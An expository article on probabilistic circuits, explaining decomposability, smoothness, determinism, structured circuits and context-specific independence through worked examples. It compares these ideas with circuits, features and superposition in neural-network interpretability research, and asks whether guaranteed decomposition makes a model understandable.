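# Decomposability in Probabilistic Circuits and Modularity in Neural Networks

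## Two kinds of model and two meanings of "circuit"

A probabilistic circuit is a machine-learning model that represents a joint probability distribution as a graph of sums and products. Its designers restrict the graph so that every product combines parts that depend on different variables, which a simple check of the graph can confirm. An ordinary neural network has no such restriction, so researchers who want to know how one works must look for separable parts after training, or change the training so that such parts form. If a model is guaranteed to split into parts, can a person understand it by reading them?

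Answering it takes some vocabulary from both fields, which share the word "circuit" and mean different things by it.

### Probability in one table

A joint probability distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values a set of variables can take. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, in *Probabilistic Circuits*, introduce the idea with the example of a Los Angeles commuter who wants to avoid traffic jams. A smaller version of this example, with invented numbers, has three yes-or-no variables: whether it rains, whether the bridge jams and whether the tunnel jams.

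| | Rain | Dry | Either weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge and tunnel both jam | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Only the bridge jams | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Only the tunnel jams | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Neither jams | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The eight numbers for the four traffic outcomes in rain and in dry weather are the joint distribution. Summing over the weather gives the right-hand column, which is the marginal distribution for the two roads. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, describes this summing as a way to ignore a variable or account for not knowing it. Also summing over one road gives the probability that the other jams, which is 0.50 for the bridge and 0.35 for the tunnel.

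Conditioning updates probabilities to account for an observation. If the commuter hears that the bridge has jammed, only the first two rows remain possible. Dividing the first by their total gives a tunnel jam a new probability of 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5, up from 0.35, so the two roads are dependent. Two variables x and y are independent when p(x, y) = p(x) p(y) for every pair of values. If the roads were independent, the probability of a jam on both would be 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175, but it is 0.25 in the table.

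The dependence disappears within the rain column. Given rain, the bridge jams with probability 0.8, the tunnel with probability 0.6, and both with probability 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48, which is 0.8 × 0.6. The same holds in the dry column, where the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The roads are conditionally independent given the weather, so a commuter who knows the weather learns nothing about the tunnel from the bridge.

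Tables like this soon become too large to use. Twenty roads and the weather would need 2²¹ entries, about two million. A Bayesian network, a graph with one node per variable and links for the dependencies, can often describe the same distribution compactly. But Choi and colleagues note that computing a marginal from a Bayesian network is #P-complete, which places it in a class of counting problems with no known fast general method. Probabilistic circuits are designed to represent the full joint distribution while keeping such calculations fast.

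### How a probabilistic circuit computes a probability

A probabilistic circuit is a directed graph with no cycles and a single output node, the root. It contains three kinds of node. An input node holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable, and outputs the probability of that variable's observed value, or its density if the variable is continuous. A density can exceed 1. A product node multiplies the outputs of the nodes that feed it, its children, and so treats them as independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of its children's outputs, with nonnegative weights that normally add up to 1. Statisticians call the result a mixture.

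A small circuit can represent the traffic table. Its root is a sum node with two product nodes as children, each with weight 0.5. Each product node has three input nodes. The first product's inputs give probability 1 to rain, 0.8 to a bridge jam and 0.6 to a tunnel jam, and the second product's inputs give 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The circuit computes the probability of rain with a jammed bridge and a clear tunnel from the inputs up. The first product is 1 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, the second is 0 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0, and the root outputs 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.16, which matches the table.

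Marginals take no extra work. *Sum-product networks* (París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez, 2020), a survey of the best-known kind of probabilistic circuit, gives the rule that an input node outputs 1 if its variable has no observed value. If both roads are jammed and the weather is unobserved, the products are 0.48 and 0.02 and the root outputs 0.25. A second pass with the weather set to rain gives 0.24, so the probability of rain given two jams is 0.24 / 0.25 = 0.96. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of links in the graph. Setting unobserved inputs to 1 gives correct marginals only if the graph meets certain conditions, mainly decomposability, which requires that the children of a product node share no variables.

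This circuit stores five free numbers, one weight and four jam probabilities, and each additional road adds two. Twenty roads would take 41 numbers instead of two million. The saving depends on all the roads jamming independently once the weather is fixed. If they don't, the circuit needs more branches or deeper nesting, and Peharz concedes that some distributions that another kind of model can describe compactly may need an exponentially larger probabilistic circuit.

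The scope of a node is the set of variables on which it depends. An input node's scope is its own variable, and the scope of any other node is the union of its children's scopes. In the traffic circuit, both products and the root have all three variables in scope. In deeper circuits, scope grows in stages. In a four-variable example from Choi and colleagues, one sum node has scope {X₁, X₂}, one product node has {X₁, X₂, X₃}, and the root has all four variables. Scope does not specify what a node contributes to the distribution over its variables.

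The branches of a sum node do not always have a known meaning. The traffic circuit is easy to read because the two branches of its root correspond to rain and dry weather. Without the weather inputs, the circuit still reproduces the right-hand column of the table exactly, but its branches are two traffic regimes without names. Choi and colleagues point out that every mixture implicitly contains a hidden variable that selects among its components. París and colleagues identify cases in which a sum node stands for one of the model's ordinary variables, as the root does when the weather inputs are present. In other cases, a person has to work out what the branches mean.

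Realistic circuits are also much bigger, with up to millions of links and parameters. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025) describes the usual layout, in which designers group nodes of the same type and scope into blocks. A block of sum nodes then multiplies its inputs by a matrix, which is the basic operation of a neural network layer.

### Weights, activations and features

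París and colleagues accept that a sum-product network is similar enough to a neural network to count as a particular type of one, but they reserve the name "neural network" for layered models with the standard operations. That convention is more useful here. A neuron in such a model takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with every input. Most current language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and blocks of neurons called MLPs transform the information at each position. Both add their results to a shared running total called the residual stream.

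These internal numbers need not be probabilities. Peharz gives the example of a classifier that learns the distribution of a label given a set of features, but offers no meaningful way to predict some of the features from the others. Freedom from probabilistic constraints has helped neural networks perform better. París and colleagues cite a sum-product network that reached 84% accuracy on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 in 2012, one of the highest scores at the time; by 2020 deep neural networks had reached 99.3%.

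It has also left people with models they cannot interpret. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a network computes its outputs by examining its weights and activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for success. It counts a network's decision-making as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. The paper divides the work into three steps: decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the descriptions are right. A probabilistic circuit already has a candidate decomposition, but it is much less clear how far that helps with describing the parts and testing the descriptions.

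In a neural network, even the first step is hard. Sharkey and colleagues find none of the obvious parts (neurons, attention heads and layers) satisfactory. Single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and layers seem too coarse. Many researchers therefore look for features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. In practice, a feature is often a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons.

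Directions matter because a network may store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which a single number h represents two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). If h is the first minus the second, a positive h indicates the first feature, a negative h the second, and zero neither. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, both are present in one input in 10,000. Three features fit into two dimensions in a similar way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A ReLU readout exactly recovers any feature that occurs alone, but all three at equal strength add up to zero, so no readout can distinguish that state from one with no features present.

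Superposition works well when features are rare, but it makes individual neurons hard to interpret. Neurons can also be hard to interpret without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features whose directions are perpendicular, and so do not overlap, but lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron therefore responds to both features. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, but it is the standard reason for expecting that a list of neurons, each with a description, would explain a network poorly.

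### One word, two objects

Choi and colleagues define a probabilistic circuit as a graph together with its parameters. The circuit is the entire model, and every probability the model outputs comes from evaluating the graph.

In interpretability research, a circuit is part of a neural network. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are features or components such as attention heads, and its edges are the flow of information between them. A much-studied example is a pair of attention heads that together let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers select a circuit to explain a particular behaviour. Some look for the smallest set of components that recovers the network's performance on a collection of similar queries, while others trace how features led to the output on one query. In both cases, the circuit leaves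 out most of the network.

A neural circuit is therefore a hypothesis about a network. Researchers test it by ablation. They switch off parts of the network, or fix them at their average values, and measure what changes. Even a circuit that passes this test may be incomplete, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. A probabilistic circuit cannot be incomplete in this way because it includes everything the model computes, but it can still fit the data badly or be far too large for anyone to read.

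"Decomposability" also has two meanings. In probabilistic circuits, it is the rule about product nodes, which a short program can check by comparing scopes. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton used the same word for the requirement that each input, parameter and calculation of a model have an intuitive explanation. A person has to judge whether a model meets Lipton's requirement. A circuit with a million unlabeled mixtures could satisfy the rule at every product node and still fail that requirement.

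## Decomposability: disjoint variables at every product

Decomposability is a condition on scopes, where φ(n) denotes the scope of a node n. A product node with children c₁, …, cₖ is decomposable if φ(cᵢ) ∩ φ(cⱼ) = ∅ for every pair of different children, and a circuit is decomposable if all its product nodes are. A program can check this without the weights or any data by computing the scope of each node from the inputs upwards and looking for overlap between the children of each product. The traffic circuit is decomposable because each of its products has one input for the weather, one for the bridge and one for the tunnel. It would not be if either product had a second bridge input.

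### Why one pass is enough

Suppose a product node multiplies f(x) by g(y), where x and y stand for two sets of variables with no member in common. Its total over all combinations of values is

Σₓ Σᵧ f(x) g(y) = Σₓ f(x) [Σᵧ g(y)] = [Σₓ f(x)] × [Σᵧ g(y)].

The first step moves f(x) out of the inner sum, which is allowed because f(x) does not depend on y. The inner sum is then a single number, so it can be moved out of the outer sum too. If x and y each contain ten yes-or-no variables, the left side has about a million terms, while the right side needs only two sums of 1,024 terms and one multiplication. The same argument holds for continuous variables, with integrals in place of sums.

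If a sum node's children have the same variables, the total of their weighted average is the weighted average of their totals. Applying this identity and the one for products from the root downwards moves the summation to the inputs, which usually have one variable each. A normalised input distribution sums to 1, so an input outputs 1 when its variable is unobserved. Observed variables are not summed over, so their inputs output their ordinary values. A single pass through the circuit therefore gives the marginal.

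The same pass can handle ranges of values. *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (Martens and Medabalimi, 2014) defines a circuit as valid if replacing each input by its integral over any chosen range gives the correct integral for the whole circuit. A valid circuit for the weather can thus give the probability that the temperature is between 10 and 20 degrees and the wind speed is below 5 metres per second. This method does not work for the probability that tomorrow is warmer than today, because that condition compares two variables instead of giving each its own range.

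### What goes wrong when factors share a variable

Suppose both children of a product node depend on a variable X with values 0 and 1. One child has the distribution (0.9, 0.1) and the other has (0.1, 0.9). Their product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at X = 0 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at X = 1, so it sums to 0.18. But a pass with X unobserved sets both children to 1 and outputs 1 × 1 = 1. The derivation fails at its first step because neither factor stays constant as X varies.

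The node is still correct at each observed value of X, and only the total is wrong. *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (Choi and Darwiche, 2017) explicitly notes that a circuit can give the right number for every complete assignment and the wrong number for marginals. For example, multiplying all of a Bayesian network's probability tables together produces a circuit that is about as small as the network itself and correct for every complete assignment. But tables for linked variables share variables, so the product isn't decomposable and the one-pass marginals can't be trusted. Finding an equivalent decomposable circuit is the computationally demanding step.

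*The Sum-Product Theorem* (Friesen and Domingos, 2016) describes a general repair. It makes one copy of the product for each value of a shared variable, fixes the variable to that value within the copy, and adds the copies together. For X, the copies for X = 0 and X = 1 contribute 0.09 each, which gives the correct total of 0.18. Each additional shared variable multiplies the number of copies, so with many shared variables the repaired circuit may be exponentially larger than the original.

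### From logical formulas to sum-product networks

The rule is older than probabilistic circuits. The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche introduced it in the late 1990s for logical formulas in negation normal form, which contain only variables, their negations, "and" and "or". His paper *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models* defines such a formula as decomposable if the parts joined by an "and" never share a variable. The formula (A or B) and (not-A or C) is not decomposable because A occurs in both parts.

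Checking whether a decomposable formula is satisfiable takes linear time, but nobody knows a fast method for formulas in general. Because the parts of each conjunction share no variables, a program can look for a way to satisfy each part separately and then combine the answers. This can fail when the parts share variables, since A and not-A are each satisfiable but not together.

Darwiche's aim was knowledge compilation, in which a program does a lot of computation once to translate a body of knowledge into a form that lets it answer many questions quickly. A later survey, *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), lists decomposability among the simplest properties that make logical circuits tractable. Probabilistic circuits use multiplication in place of "and" and addition in place of "or". According to Choi and Darwiche, Darwiche's early work compiled arithmetic circuits from Bayesian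 networks, and Lowd and Domingos began learning them directly from data in 2008.

In *Sum-Product Networks*, Poon and Domingos (2011) instead asked under what general conditions a program can efficiently compute a model's partition function. This is the total of the scores the model assigns, and many probabilistic models need it because their scores don't add up to 1 and must be divided by the total to become probabilities. Poon and Domingos proposed sum-product networks as their answer, and trained networks with 36 layers to fill in the missing halves of photographs. Completing an image or computing a marginal took less than a second, and the marginals were exact. In the deep probabilistic networks they used for comparison, estimating a marginal could take minutes or hours, with no guarantee of accuracy.

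Friesen and Domingos then generalised the result. Their sum-product theorem states that summing any decomposable function takes time linear in the function's size. The "sum" and "product" can be any pair of operations that forms a commutative semiring, which mainly means that the product distributes over the sum, as in a(b + c) = ab + ac. The derivation above uses only such laws. The theorem covers Darwiche's test for satisfiability when the operations are "or" and "and", and marginals when they are ordinary addition and multiplication.

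Throughout this history, researchers adopted the rule to make computation efficient, not to make models easier to understand. Poon and Domingos interpreted sum nodes as hidden variables and product nodes as features, but they justified the architecture by its efficient inference. Any claim that decomposability also helps people understand a model needs separate evidence.

### Smoothness, determinism and consistency

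To guarantee correct marginals, a decomposable circuit must also be smooth, meaning that all children of each sum node have the same scope. Poon and Domingos call this property completeness.

Choi and Darwiche give a small example of what goes wrong when the branches of a sum mention different variables. Their function of two yes-or-no variables equals 0 when A is true and B is false, and 1 otherwise. The circuit's inputs are indicators such as [A], which outputs 1 if A could still be true given the observations, and 0 if not. The circuit [A][B] + [not A] is correct for all four combinations of values. But if A is false and B is unobserved, the circuit outputs 1 when the total should be 2, one for each value of B. Its second branch doesn't mention B, so it counts two combinations as one. Replacing that branch with [not A]([B] + [not B]) fixes the error.

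The same fix works for any circuit, and it multiplies the size by at most roughly the number of variables. For circuits that split their variables according to a single tree, Shih, Beame and colleagues (2019) found a near-linear method in *Smoothing Structured Decomposable Circuits*. Smoothing still takes some computation, though not much, and Choi and Darwiche criticise the sum-product theorem because its proof assumes that correcting for missing variables takes constant time. They knew of no justified algorithm that achieves the claimed speed on circuits that aren't smooth.

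Choi and Darwiche also explain how decomposability and smoothness work together. They select part of the circuit by starting at the root and following one child at each sum node and every child at each product node. Decomposability ensures that this part contains at most one value for each variable, and smoothness ensures at least one, so every possible selection corresponds to a single row of the full probability table. The circuit's output is the sum of the contributions from the selections that agree with the observations.

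A circuit that is neither decomposable nor smooth can still give correct answers if its errors cancel. In an example from Poon and Domingos, ½[A][B][not B] + ½[A], the first term counts too much when B is unobserved and the second counts too little by the same amount. Martens and Medabalimi prove that testing validity directly is co-NP-hard for a slightly generalised kind of sum-product network. They also show that, under a somewhat stronger definition of validity, decomposability and smoothness are necessary as well as sufficient. These results are a good reason to impose conditions that a program can check from the scopes.

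Determinism is a separate condition that applies to sum nodes. A sum node is deterministic if, for every complete assignment, at most one of its children has a nonzero output. The traffic circuit is deterministic if it includes the weather inputs, because rain sets the dry branch to zero and dry weather sets the rain branch to zero. Without those inputs it is not deterministic, because both branches give some probability to every pattern of jams.

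Computing marginals doesn't require determinism, but the standard fast method for finding the most probable assignment does. That method replaces every sum with a maximum. In the traffic circuit without weather inputs, it gives two clear roads a value of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The true probability is 0.40, because the rain branch adds 0.04, which the maximum discards. Two clear roads are still the most probable outcome here, but in other circuits the discarded amounts can change which assignment ranks first. Choi and Darwiche report that Poon and Domingos used this method on networks without determinism and missed the problem. Deciding whether any assignment exceeds a given probability is NP-complete for circuits that are only decomposable and smooth, but requiring determinism can make a circuit exponentially larger.

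Poon and Domingos proposed consistency as a weaker condition that can replace decomposability for true-or-false variables. It lets the children of a product share a variable, as long as no child contains the indicator for "true" while another contains the indicator for "false". The product [A][A] is consistent but not decomposable. Repeating the indicator doesn't change the product's value, because 0 times 0 is 0 and 1 times 1 is 1. The earlier product of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is inconsistent because both children contain both indicators.

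The extra freedom of consistency brought little benefit. Peharz proved that any smooth and consistent circuit can be converted into a smooth and decomposable one, with size increasing by at most a factor linear in the number of variables. Looking back, he describes consistency and unnormalised weights, both early innovations of sum-product networks, as "quite vacuous". Decomposability has remained the standard condition.

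### One variable tree or several

Decomposability applies to each product node separately, so two products with the same scope may split it differently. Structured decomposability prevents this by requiring every product to follow one variable tree, or vtree, which is a binary tree with one variable at each leaf. Each internal node divides the variables below it into a left group and a right group, and any product node whose scope is those variables must divide them in the same way. For example, a vtree over four variables might first separate {A, B} from {C, D} and then separate the members of each pair.

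The following circuit is decomposable but has no such tree:

p(A, B, C, D) = ½ f(A, B) g(C, D) + ½ h(A, C) k(B, D).

Both products obey the rule, but one separates AB from CD and the other separates AC from BD. *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) illustrates the difference with a circuit whose root has four products, two that split the variables one way and two that split them the other way.

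Suppose the variables are bits, and each of f, g, h and k gives probability ½ to 00 and ½ to 11. In the first branch A always equals B and C equals D, while in the second A equals C and B equals D. Marginals still take one pass to compute. For example, the probability that A and B are both 0 is ½ × ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.375. But A is grouped with B in one branch and with C in the other, so a person reading the circuit has to keep track of two hierarchies, and a larger circuit could have many more.

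The main computational reason to require one tree is that it makes circuits easy to multiply. Multiplying f(A, B) g(C, D) by a product with the same split, r(A, B) s(C, D), gives [f r](A, B) × [g s](C, D). The result is also decomposable, and the same step works inside each bracket. Multiplying f(A, B) g(C, D) by h(A, C) k(B, D) allows no such regrouping, because each factor shares a variable with both factors of the other product. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) shows that when two circuits split their shared variables in the same way, multiplying them takes time and space at most proportional to the product of their sizes.

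Multiplying circuits is useful for tasks such as conditioning a model on a logical constraint or controlling the text that a language model generates, but it is #P-hard in general when the circuits have different structures. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Arenas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty in some cases by rebuilding one circuit to follow the other's tree. For a class the paper calls contiguous circuits, this allows multiplication in polynomial or quasi-polynomial time. The method first turns a smooth structured circuit into a tree-shaped Bayesian network with one hidden variable for each internal node of the variable tree. The hidden variable for {A, B} has one state for each product node with that scope. A structured circuit therefore has a single hierarchy, although the states of its hidden variables have no names.

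Structured circuits can be less compact than other decomposable circuits. In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that some functions have a decomposable circuit of polynomial size but no structured circuit of polynomial size. They also tried joining circuits with different trees under a shared sum node. On artificial data that mixed two patterns of dependence, the average prediction loss fell from 6.22 for the best single-tree circuit to 5.43. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, it stayed at 6.53. Current training methods apparently can't make much use of the extra freedom on real text. The rule doesn't determine whether designers choose the splits by hand or from data.

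### A circuit in which every node has a plain meaning

Parity, the property of being even or odd, gives an unusually readable circuit. For example, the uniform distribution over four-bit strings with an even number of ones assigns probability 1/8 to each of the eight such strings, including 0000, 0110 and 1111, and probability 0 to the other eight. Darwiche illustrated decomposable formulas with the odd version of this example, and Poon and Domingos used a five-bit even version for sum-product networks.

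The circuit divides the string into two blocks, bits 1 and 2 and bits 3 and 4. Each block has an "even" node and an "odd" node, both of them sum nodes:

- Even₁₂ is an equal mixture of 00 and 11 on the first two bits.
- Odd₁₂ is an equal mixture of 01 and 10 on the same bits.
- Even₃₄ and Odd₃₄ are the same mixtures on the last two bits.

A string has an even number of ones if both blocks are even or both are odd, so the root is

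p = ½ (Even₁₂ × Even₃₄) + ½ (Odd₁₂ × Odd₃₄).

For 0000, both even nodes output ½ and both odd nodes output 0, so the root outputs ½ × ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 × 0 = 1/8. The table gives the outputs for this and several other inputs, where a question mark means an unobserved bit.

| Input | Even₁₂ | Odd₁₂ | Even₃₄ | Odd₃₄ | Root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0000 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1/8 |
| 0110 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1/8 |
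| 0111 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 011? | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1/8 |
| 1??? | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| ???? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The string 0111 gets probability 0 because its first block is odd and its second is even, and the root has no product for that combination. The next row is the marginal probability of 011?. Dividing the probability of 0110 by this marginal gives (1/8) / (1/8) = 1, so if the first three bits are 011, the fourth must be 0.

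This circuit has all the properties defined above. Every product combines different bits or different blocks, and the children of each sum node have the same scope. In a complete string, each block is either even or odd, never both, so the circuit is deterministic. All the products follow one variable tree, which separates the first two bits from the last two and then separates the bits within each pair.

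The circuit also stays small as the string grows. A larger block is even if its two halves have the same parity and odd if they differ, so a block of any length needs only two sum nodes and four products. For 20 bits, the circuit has 151 nodes, including inputs. A plain mixture would need a separate component for each of the 524,288 even strings, because a component that treats the bits as independent and gives probability to two even strings must also give some to an odd one. Poon and Domingos also use the even strings as an example of a distribution that can be represented compactly, but not by a single product of factors that each cover only a few bits. Any two bits remain dependent once all the others are known, because their combined parity is then fixed.

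A person can read the whole circuit without examining any data. Each even or odd node represents the parity of its block, and each product represents a combination of parities. The circuit is readable because the rest of it depends on each block only through its parity, which is a familiar property. Decomposability doesn't identify that property. Even₁₂ and Odd₁₂ have the same scope, bits 1 and 2, so a check of the scopes can't tell them apart. The division into blocks isn't special to this distribution either, since pairing bit 1 with bit 3 and bit 2 with bit 4 would give an equally small and readable circuit for the same eight strings.

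## Independence in context and dependence in the whole

A product node models its children as independent, but this usually doesn't mean their variables are independent in the world. Most product nodes lie below at least one sum node, which mixes distributions, and mixing usually makes the variables dependent.

Two yes-or-no variables are enough to show this. Rain records whether it rains on a given day, and Umbrella records whether a certain person carries an umbrella. The root of the circuit is a sum node with two product nodes as children, each with weight ½. In the "high" branch, Rain and Umbrella both have probability 0.9. In the "low" branch, both have probability 0.1. The probability of rain and an umbrella together is

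½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41.

Rain and an umbrella each have probability 0.5, so they would occur together with probability 0.25 if they were independent. But their joint probability is 0.41, so rain raises the probability of an umbrella from 0.5 to 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82, even though the two variables are independent within each product.

### What a product node guarantees

The dependence comes entirely from the difference between the branches. Suppose the branches have weights w and 1 − w, Rain has probabilities r₁ and r₂ in them, and Umbrella has u₁ and u₂. Then

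P(both) − P(Rain) P(Umbrella) = w (1 − w) (r₁ − r₂) (u₁ − u₂).

In this example, it is ½ × ½ × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is the gap between 0.41 and 0.25. If Umbrella had the same probability in both branches, the gap would be zero and the variables would be independent, even with a sum node at the root. With three or more branches, the variables can also be independent because the differences between branches cancel. A sum node with product nodes below it therefore doesn't show whether the variables are dependent or independent.

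Zhao, Melibari and Poupart (2015), in *On the Relationship between Sum-Product Networks and Bayesian Networks*, state exactly what a product node does guarantee. They associate each sum node with a hidden variable, whose value is the branch chosen and whose probabilities are the sum's weights. Take a product node p with children p₁, …, pₖ, and follow any path from the root down to p. Let h be the choices that the path makes at the sum nodes along the way, and let X(p) be the variables in p's scope. Then

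P(X(p) | h) = P(X(p₁) | h) × … × P(X(pₖ) | h).

The children are independent given h, but the equation doesn't show whether they are independent under other choices. In the Rain and Umbrella circuit, h is either "high" or "low". If a product has no sum node above it, h is empty, so its children are independent in the model's whole distribution.

### Contexts with and without names

*Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 1996) had already defined this kind of independence by weakening ordinary conditional independence, which must hold for every value of the conditioning variables. In the simplest case, a context c is one particular assignment of values, and X and Y are independent in c if P(X | Y, c) = P(X | c) for every value of Y that can occur with c. For instance, the crew and the fuel don't affect whether a flight leaves if the airport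 is closed, but both matter if it is open. If all these variables are yes-or-no, a full table for the flight has eight probabilities, one for each combination of airport, crew and fuel. At most five are different, because the four for a closed airport are equal.

Boutilier and colleagues store such a table as a decision tree and look for variables missing from every path compatible with the context. Any such variable is irrelevant in that context. The test can miss other irrelevant variables, because two branches may happen to contain the same numbers. Probabilistic circuits have the same limitation. Their structure doesn't show independences that depend on parameter values, such as when the Umbrella probability is equal in both branches.

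The context in the airport example has a name that anyone can understand, but a circuit's contexts are choices at sum nodes, which often have no names. In *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models*, Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difficulty with a learned circuit for three yes-or-no variables, Write, Study and Pass. One of its products treats all three as independent, while another separates Write from the other two, which remain dependent. Each product's context is initially just the set of data points that the circuit assigns to it, and describing such a set exactly can require a number of parameters exponential in the number of variables. Karanam and colleagues therefore approximate the contexts with rules about observed variables.

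Converting the circuit into a Bayesian network makes the hidden variables explicit without naming them. The 2015 method of Zhao and colleagues produces a two-layer network, with one hidden variable for each sum node in the upper layer and the observed variables in the lower layer. An arrow runs from each hidden variable to every observed variable in its sum node's scope. For Rain and Umbrella, the network has one hidden variable, whose values are high and low, with arrows to both.

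In a large circuit, Rain might have hundreds of hidden parents. Most are irrelevant in any given context, because once the root has selected a branch, sum nodes that occur only in other branches have no effect. The arrows can't show this, so Zhao and colleagues record it in the probability tables, which they store as decision diagrams. These are like decision trees but can reuse identical parts. This keeps the network's size at most proportional to the circuit's size times the number of variables, and applying a standard inference algorithm to the network recovers the circuit.

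Karanam and colleagues argue that the hidden variables make the converted network uninterpretable. That seems too strong for small models, where a person can sometimes guess what a hidden variable means from the cases it groups together, although the conversion doesn't help them guess.

The hidden variables also raise a technical problem. For example, a root might choose between workdays and holidays, while a second sum node in the workday branch chooses between an early and a late commute. Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016), in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, point out that Poon and Domingos's original account doesn't specify the commute variable's value on holidays, and that adding the hidden variable to the circuit can break smoothness. They add a "twin" sum node, which supplies probabilities for the commute variable in the holiday branch.

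The twin's weights can be any that add up to 1, because they don't affect the observed variables. If they equal the original weights, the commute choice is independent of the root's choice, and the result is the two-layer network from 2015. Otherwise the two choices are dependent. A fixed circuit therefore doesn't determine how its hidden variables are related.

### How contexts multiply

A plain mixture has one hidden choice that affects every variable. *Sum-Product Graphical Models* (2017) explains that a sum-product network can have a hierarchy of choices, some of which affect only a few variables. The number of combinations then grows quickly.

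Suppose every sum node has two branches, every product divides its variables into two groups, and the division continues down to single variables. Let C(n) be the number of combinations of choices available from a sum node with n variables. A single variable has an input node and no choice, so C(1) = 1. A larger sum node offers two products, and if each divides the variables into groups of k and n − k, then

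C(n) = 2 × C(k) × C(n − k).

The solution is C(n) = 2ⁿ⁻¹ for every choice of k, because separating n variables always takes n − 1 divisions and a two-way choice comes before each one. This gives 524,288 combinations of choices for 20 variables and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100.

Each combination gives one of the selections that Choi and Darwiche used to explain one-pass marginals. Zhao, Poupart and Gordon show in *A Unified Approach for Learning the Parameters of Sum-Product Networks* (2016) that each selection is a tree that multiplies one input distribution per variable. They count the trees by setting all inputs and weights to 1 and evaluating the circuit. For the four-bit parity circuit, this gives 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8 trees, one for each string with an even number of 1s.

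The number of trees is often much smaller than the number of joint settings of the hidden variables. The parity circuit has five sum nodes with two branches each, so its hidden variables have 2⁵ = 32 joint settings. But each tree uses only three of the sum nodes, and the hidden variables of the other two can take any of their four joint settings without changing the tree, so there are 32 / 4 = 8 trees.

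### One part in many contexts

A circuit stays small because its contexts share parts. A 20-bit parity circuit that splits off one bit at a time has 151 nodes. If every context had its own copy of the nodes below it, the circuit would have 3,145,723. The node for "the last two bits contain an even number of ones" is shared by 131,072 contexts, one for each setting of the first 18 bits with an even number of ones.

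If several parents share a subcircuit, the model has the same distribution over that subcircuit's variables in every context that leads to it. The parity node is still easy to understand because a single fact, that the number of ones so far is even, describes all 131,072 of its contexts. Decomposability doesn't guarantee such a fact, and in a trained circuit the contexts that share a node might have nothing in common that a person could put into words.

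A description of a shared node based on one parent may be wrong for another, so anyone trying to understand a circuit one part at a time has to check the description against every context in which the node is used. Adjusting a weight inside a shared subcircuit to fix the model's behaviour in one context also changes its behaviour in the others, unless the designer first makes a separate copy of the subcircuit.

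### The distribution does not fix the parts

Circuits with different parts can also give the same distribution over Rain and Umbrella, as the following circuits do. Each has two branches of weight ½, and each pair of numbers gives the probability of Rain and then of Umbrella.

| Circuit | One branch | Other branch | Probability of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original mixture | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.41 |
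| Split on Rain | (1, 0.82) | (0, 0.18) | 0.41 |
| Split on Umbrella | (0.82, 1) | (0.18, 0) | 0.41 |

Branches with probabilities (0.5 + a, 0.5 + b) and (0.5 − a, 0.5 − b) also work whenever a × b = 0.16 and neither a nor b exceeds 0.5.

These circuits support different explanations of the same day. Suppose it rains and the person has no umbrella. The original mixture assigns this day to its two branches with equal probability. The split on Rain assigns it to the rain branch with certainty, and the split on Umbrella assigns it to the no-umbrella branch with certainty. Days with rain or an umbrella but not both make up 18% of the total, so the disagreement isn't rare. More data on the same two variables can't resolve it, because all these circuits fit equally well. *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* (2022) notes a similar problem for circuits compiled from causal graphs with hidden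 variables, whose best-fitting parameters are not unique.

Requiring determinism would remove most of this freedom but still leave a choice between two circuits. The only deterministic circuits with two branches for this distribution are the split on Rain and the split on Umbrella, and the contexts in both have plain names.

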